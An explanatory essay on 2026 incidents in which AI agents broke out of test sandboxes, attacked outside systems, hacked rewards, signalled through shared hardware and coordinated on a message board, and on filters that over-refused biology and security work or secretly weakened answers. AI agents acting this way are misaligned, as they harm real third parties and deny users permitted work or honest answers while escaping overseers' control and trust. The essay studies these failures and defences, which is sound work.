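The failures Anthropic reported required much less ingenuity. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

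OpenAI made a similar mistake soon after the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's security upgrades had not been enough. According to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026), a model got online during a training run on 20 September through a badly configured DNS server, which turns website names into addresses. OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days.

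In a cybersecurity test that began on 25 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. OpenAI reports that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. The institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond those limits. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* names Anthropic's Mythos as the other model. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the agents took sustained action against real people.

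### A flaw, an opening or a missing barrier

In these failures, the barrier had a flaw, the operator had left an opening on purpose, or the operator wrongly believed a barrier existed. The Hugging Face incident involved all three.

| Event | Flaw in the barrier | Opening left on purpose | Barrier believed present but absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | Weaknesses in the package service | Access to the package service | Separation between agents |
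| Trail of Bits' test | Known and unknown weaknesses in the virtual machine and the computer running it | The virtual machine's network connection | None reported |
| Anthropic's four incidents | None reported | None reported | Isolation from the internet |
| OpenAI's September incident | None reported | None reported | Isolation from the internet |
| UK institute's test | None reported | Live internet access | None reported |

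Cases where a barrier was missing are the weakest evidence against removing connections as a safety approach. The case for removal is that an agent cannot use a connection that does not exist, and in Anthropic's tests the connection existed. These were failures of execution, but they are likely to recur. If a company changes its network settings 200 times a year and one change in 500 accidentally opens a hole, it has about a one-in-three chance of opening at least one that year. OpenAI similarly says that production systems change quickly and that several harmless-looking changes can combine into a gap.

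Mistakes of this kind are at least easy to check for. An ordinary program inside the sandbox can try to reach an outside address every few minutes and raise an alarm if it succeeds. The program does not have to be as capable as the agent, but it will find only the routes that someone thought to test.

Flaws are harder to assess because their importance depends on what the barrier is made of. A virtual machine is a large piece of software, and it confines a program completely only if its code contains no exploitable mistakes. Finding such mistakes takes skilled mental work, which AI models can now do at little expense. Dinaburg's result is therefore good evidence that a virtual machine is friction against a model with strong hacking skills, even if it was a hard barrier against earlier models. It is much weaker evidence about an unplugged cable, which has no code to search for mistakes.

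The agent had full control of the virtual machine by 9 July, which people who think friction and hard barriers differ only in degree could reasonably cite as evidence. Defenders of hard barriers can point to the network controls, which blocked the agent's direct connection that day, so it still needed Artifactory to get out.

Artifactory is also the most serious evidence against the philosophy, because OpenAI opened that route deliberately. Better execution would have fixed the flaws in the service, but the agents would still have been connected to a machine that could reach the internet. An agent that installs software has to get it from somewhere, and testers need a way to send in tasks and collect results, so removing every connection would make the agent much less useful. If any connection remains, the agent's confinement depends on whatever controls that connection, which is usually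 more software.

OpenAI could have left a narrower opening, however. Copying the packages in advance to a disk that agents could read but not change would probably have closed both the route to the internet and the message board. Tasks that needed an unforeseen package would then have failed. The philosophy still holds in a weaker form, where designers remove every means the task doesn't need and treat the rest as places where an agent may get through.

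The UK institute's test was different because the institute had not tried to make it impossible for the agents to reach other targets. Only a passage in the agents' instructions separated the permitted targets from the rest of the internet. Such an instruction is friction, so the test provides little evidence about whether hard barriers hold.

### Training on a copy of the web

OpenAI first responded to the Hugging Face incident by removing Artifactory from the research environment, stopping ExploitGym, and, on 25 July, ending all training and use of the research model.

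It then rebuilt the barriers around its research systems in layers and added controls meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. Saltzer and Schroeder's descriptor register also had to be protected from changes by the program it confined.

These changes did not prevent the September incident. In October, OpenAI took all training of its most advanced models offline. Constantin reports that the models now search and browse a cached copy of the web. An agent can still learn to do research this way, but it has no live website to attack or use to pass on a message. OpenAI intends to keep this training offline until better safeguards exist.

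Even this is not full isolation, which the company says is not yet possible. The company deliberately leaves openings because tests need some outside links to run and staff need links to watch them.

OpenAI tested the new arrangement by having teams of its strongest models, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber, try to get online, cross internal boundaries, and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be separate. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million, 200 billion tokens would cost $1 million, which is modest for a company of this size but far more than most organisations spend on testing a sandbox.

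Some agents combined several flaws to escape from the small virtual machines that OpenAI uses as sandboxes. Others sent signals between separate machines through shared hardware. Separating programs in software does not fully isolate them if they run on the same equipment, so OpenAI added monitoring for these hidden channels. It also sent fixes to the open-source projects whose software it relied on, including the Linux kernel.

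OpenAI concluded that the agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss. This is weaker than concluding that they had found no way out. The outermost protection is therefore partly detection, which is friction, and the conclusion is only as reliable as the monitors. The company also expects future models to find flaws it does not yet know about.

Those monitors have a better view than they did in July, when no monitor covered the reasoning of the agents in the ExploitGym tests. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached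 Hugging Face, though it made that estimate with hindsight, after studying the incident. The intrusion took most of a day to spread, so a response within half an hour would still have been fast enough to make a difference.

The UK institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after its own incident. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments. It was able to resume most of its work by 1 October. Narrower internet access removes some of the means that the agents misused, and live monitoring adds friction to the rest. Anthropic took a simpler approach on 9 October and cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Constantin notes.

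### Should the agent's aims change instead?

Another reading of these events is that developers should put more of their effort into shaping what agents try to do. Stronger barriers would have helped, but the barriers at OpenAI and Anthropic came under attack only because agents kept pushing at limits that their developers expected them to respect. In a separate account of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI says that when earlier models reached the limits of a sandbox, they would stop and return to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

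In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished capability control, which limits what an AI system can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. Capability control can include confining the system, keeping it weak or ignorant, or shutting it down when it trips an alarm. Bostrom regarded capability control as temporary at best, because people would eventually want to let a very capable system out and use it, and its motives would then have to be good.

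The division between capability control and motivation selection differs from the one between friction and hard barriers. An alarm and an unplugged cable both control capability, but only the unplugged cable is a hard barrier. Refusal training is a simple form of motivation selection, and it works as friction.

OpenAI's investigation supports the view that motives matter. The company found that its training had rewarded models for earning high scores in ways its developers did not intend, a problem known as reward hacking. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface offered no way to set one. The agent took control of its test machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

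Every reward of this kind taught the model to probe its surroundings, and the probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The problem extends beyond one company. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the UK institute found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.

The impossible tasks made this worse because agents had no acceptable way to give up. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and stopping scores 0. If an agent cannot solve the task honestly but has a 5% chance of cheating undetected, cheating scores 0.05 on average, so training favours it over stopping. If the grader gave 0.2 for stopping safely, training would favour stopping.

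It would also reward an agent more for stopping than for trying a hard task it had a 10% chance of solving honestly, even though developers want models to persist with hard problems. The grader could reward stopping only on broken tasks, but someone would have to know which tasks are broken. OpenAI knows that no model has solved the 198 tasks. That doesn't establish that they are impossible.

OpenAI has chosen this approach despite the difficulty. It is expanding its use of graders that check how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also training agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. On the message board, one agent hesitated because an attack on Hugging Face seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission.

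A few agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and declined to take part, and one group rejected a proposal to email a real person for access. This shows that training can affect how an agent responds to such an opportunity. However, the agents that refused did not stop the others, which shows the limits of training that succeeds with only some agents.

OpenAI later measured how often models would attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when models ran with the instructions and harness that its customers' models normally use. That is a large effect for an easy change, but if 10% of runs would otherwise have included an attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave attacks in about ten of every 10,000 runs. In July, one agent's discovery was enough to help many others. As with other friction, enough runs can offset the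 improvement.

An agent with good motives might also attack a real company if it mistakes the company for part of a game. Anthropic's testers had told the models that nothing around them was real, and the UK institute said it could not yet be certain when its agent understood that its actions had real effects. Isolation protects the company whatever the agent believes. To get the same protection from motives, developers would have to train agents to take seriously evidence that a target is real, even when their instructions say it is not.

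Isolation remains the main protection during training, when the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident developed. Bostrom's argument applies fully after release, when most of that isolation is gone. The evidence on whether models' motives will be safe enough to rely on by then is mixed at best. In simulations that AISI published in September, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains (software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's previous models did.

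## What each kind of safeguard costs legitimate users

Isolating a model during training mainly inconveniences the company's own researchers. After release, the model's safeguards also affect customers, most of whom intend no harm.

A defender and an attacker can both give a model a program's code and ask it, in the same words, to find a flaw that would let an intruder take control. The same answer would help the defender fix the flaw and the attacker exploit it. This is an example of the dual-use problem, which arises because many abilities that are useful for causing harm are also useful for preventing it, and a request may not reveal which the person intends.

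A filter that reads only the request cannot solve this problem. When it reads a request, the odds that an attacker sent it change as follows:

odds after reading = odds before × P(wording | attacker) / P(wording | defender)

If attackers and defenders use the same wording equally often, the wording doesn't help a filter tell them apart. If one request in 100 with that wording comes from an attacker, blocking them all stops 99 defenders for every attacker. Other requests contain better clues, such as the name of a target. But the user supplies those clues, as Wybitul points out, so an attacker can claim to maintain the program they are targeting.

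Friction burdens attackers and honest users alike, and it may burden honest users more. An attacker who expects a large profit has good reason to spend an afternoon rewording a request, while a defender with 50 other flaws to deal with may give up. The defender also may not want to risk losing an account by trying jailbreaks.

Removing an ability takes it from legitimate users as well as attackers, and no credential or rewording brings it back. It can also damage related abilities, as unlearning does, while strict permissions stop agents from finishing some ordinary tasks. But a less dangerous model can have looser filters. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5, and its cybersecurity filter interrupts users less often than the one on the more capable Claude Fable 5.

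### How often filters block ordinary work

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to a weaker model (initially Opus 4.8), and the app tells the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Businesses that connect their own software to the model get a refusal unless they have switched fallbacks on.

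At launch, Anthropic said that it had set the classifiers cautiously and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers found higher rates, which *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collected:

| Who measured | What they counted | Share blocked or rerouted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users' sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a broad set of tests | About 8% |
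| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures are compatible. Anthropic, which sells the model, chose to report an average over all its users, many of whom never ask about science or security. If one user in 25 were a biologist and the classifiers interrupted all of the biologists' sessions, the average would be only 4%. Difficult science makes up far more of the outside tests than of ordinary use, so the tests overstate the burden on a typical customer.

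The loss can be large for affected users. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

An anonymous tester tried 120 harmless exam questions soon after Fable 5 launched. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that the classifiers blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. The sample is tiny, but the result fits Anthropic's account. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company acknowledges that it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked so that it could offer everything else weeks or months sooner.

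In July, it-daily reported that Fable 5 also blocked or rerouted ordinary work in C, C++ and Rust when files contained common programming terms such as "unsafe" or "hook". Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before the launch, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

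Anthropic has since reduced the burden. In August it rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users of Fable 5.1, released in September, could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session. Anthropic had a commercial reason to act. The head of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that the interruptions were one reason some customers wanted to rely less on Claude, though that person has an interest in customers using several models.

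The August update mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Such research can look very much like weapons work. For example, the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

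### Refusals during a cyberattack

Security teams have complained most about refusals, because a delay during an attack gives the intruder more time. According to Bianco's *The safety penalty* (2026), the hosted model that Hugging Face normally used refused to help analyse evidence from the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, but the change delayed its response. Few organisations have the expertise to make that switch during an emergency.

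Bianco works for Talos, Cisco's security division, which sells help responding to attacks. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, similarly complained to CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on detecting and investigating intrusions. Both men have a professional interest in fewer restrictions, and Lee was describing only his first tests. The Hugging Face case is stronger evidence because the refusal interrupted a real investigation.

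Bianco argues that attackers avoid this problem by running open-weight models that don't refuse. That is true of attackers who are satisfied with those models, but those who want the strongest hosted model face the same filters as defenders. He also says that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, defenders can use them too, and a team that sets one up in advance loses much less when its main model refuses. Bianco recommends that teams measure how often their models refuse and keep such a fallback ready.

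### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against work on developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. When the model detected such work, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card.

Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the methods Anthropic said it could use: altering the user's prompt, changing the model's internal activity while it answers, or using a version of the model with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that these interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

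Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was still letting itself use its best model for the research it hindered elsewhere. These critics had an interest because the restriction could affect their own work, but Goldman notes that AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic objected too. Anthropic also had an interest, because the safeguard hindered its competitors as well as any developer who might build a dangerous model.

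Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within 48 hours, so flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8. The company said it had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one to learn what triggers it. A visible safeguard would therefore have to block more harmless requests than a hidden one to be equally hard to evade.

The explanation is plausible, since attackers do use refusals to guide their next attempt. But it covers only the requests that the safeguard changes. Mowshowitz argues that a hidden safeguard also burdens everyone who wonders whether it has affected them. If those people send 3% of requests, the safeguard casts doubt on 100 times as many requests as it changes. Mowshowitz would prefer a visible safeguard that triggers ten times as often, because users would know when it had acted and could still get an answer from Opus 4.8.

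### Deciding by who is asking

If the wording of a request cannot separate defenders from attackers, the person's identity might. In the 2025 proposal, Wybitul suggests classifying what the model writes by subject and then checking the user's credentials:

1. The model starts to answer, and a classifier decides whether the answer belongs to a high-risk subject, such as advanced virology.
2. If it does, the system checks whether the user has the verification that subject requires.
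3. A verified user gets the answer, and the system keeps a record. Anyone else gets a refusal that explains which verification is missing.

Most questions would need no verification. For high-risk subjects, an outside company would confirm the user's work email address and ask their institution to vouch for them. The system would allow borderline answers but record them for review, and would refuse plainly harmful requests from everyone.

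This could also stop a user from splitting a weapons question into innocent-looking parts. A question about which viral features human antibodies recognise sounds harmless, but it would still count as advanced virology and require verification. Wybitul also suggests storing each risky subject in a small part of the model, so that using that part would trigger the check, but this was untested at the time.

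Verification can change the odds that a user is an attacker, even when the wording of a request doesn't help. Suppose 95% of defenders pass the check but only 2% of attackers do. If one applicant in 100 is an attacker, about one verified user in 4,700 will be an attacker. The other 5% of defenders lose access despite having done nothing wrong.

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted access on a similar principle but chose the organisations itself. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a small group of organisations that protect widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. SC Media reports that Anthropic announced another 150 organisations around the start of June. The successor, Mythos 5, is Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted.

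In August, Anthropic found a way to serve more defenders without giving them the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a particular result, such as a suggested fix. Customers cannot send the model requests at all, so this is a hard barrier against asking for an attack, however the request is worded.

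Attackers can still misuse the results, since a list of flaws helps them as much as it helps defenders. Anthropic says its scanning product is for code the customer owns. But much of the software that companies run is open source, so a flaw in one customer's copy often exists in everyone else's.

### What can go wrong with identity checks

Restricted access gives a lot of power to whoever decides who qualifies. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricting access concentrates control in a few companies and US agencies, and draws money and attention away from repairing vulnerable software. Volunteers who maintain important programs may have no institution to vouch for them. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which helps some of these volunteers, but the company still decides who gets help.

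A government can also decide who qualifies for access. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer.

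*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity. The department kept the option of restoring them. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI.

The order also illustrates the dual-use problem. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers got past the safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic called this routine defensive work and said much weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish its order. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than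 99% of the time, and acknowledged that the classifier would also interrupt harmless programming more often.

Attackers can also get past identity checks in simpler ways, such as stealing a verified user's password or bribing an employee. If 20% of attackers pass in the earlier example, about one verified user in 470 is an attacker, ten times as many as before. Checks on institutions are especially weak against governments, because a state weapons programme can run a real laboratory with real staff and email addresses.

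Someone who steals the weights avoids the checks. A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to do this, and its classifiers send suspected attempts to a weaker model. Anthropic also keeps all business customers' Fable 5 conversations for 30 days to help detect attacks, which also burdens legitimate users. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because its private questions would have been stored.

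Open models trail the best hosted ones by only months, so similar capabilities soon become openly available even if no one steals or copies a restricted model. The Stimson Center sees this as a reason to spend less effort on restricting access, but Project Glasswing was meant to use that kind of delay to fix software.

### Defences outside the model

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that developers are trying to prevent misuse in the wrong place. Its main example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say only that a project has an urgent deadline, and the model that writes it never sees the harmful attachment. To refuse all phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too.

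Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences placed where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites can block a phishing attack whether a person or a model wrote the message, so honest users can keep a model that writes emails. They make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. Like Barak, they also see value in monitoring accounts.

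Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the only way to be certain a model wouldn't help bioterrorists was for it to refuse all bioengineering. This predicted one of Fable 5's problems well, since the model blocked almost all biology when Anthropic launched it two years later. But downstream defences also impose burdens, some of them on people who never use AI. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that everyone must now judge whether a realistic video is genuine.

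The argument is weakest where downstream defences are slow or a single failure would be catastrophic, as with an epidemic. Vaccines and better ventilation would reduce the damage, but perhaps only after many people had died. In such cases, stopping the attacker earlier is worth more, even if it also obstructs many legitimate researchers.

Narayanan and Kapoor were less worried about biological weapons because the information was already online and the practical steps were the hard part. Newer models help with more than finding information. Mowshowitz reports that in an exercise Anthropic ran with Mythos 5, two of three teams of general biologists produced better plans than all three teams of specialists. Experts estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. Six teams are too few to be conclusive, and they only wrote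 plans and grew nothing in a laboratory. The practical steps may therefore still stop many novices, and controls on laboratory materials and equipment could make those steps harder without blocking anyone's questions.
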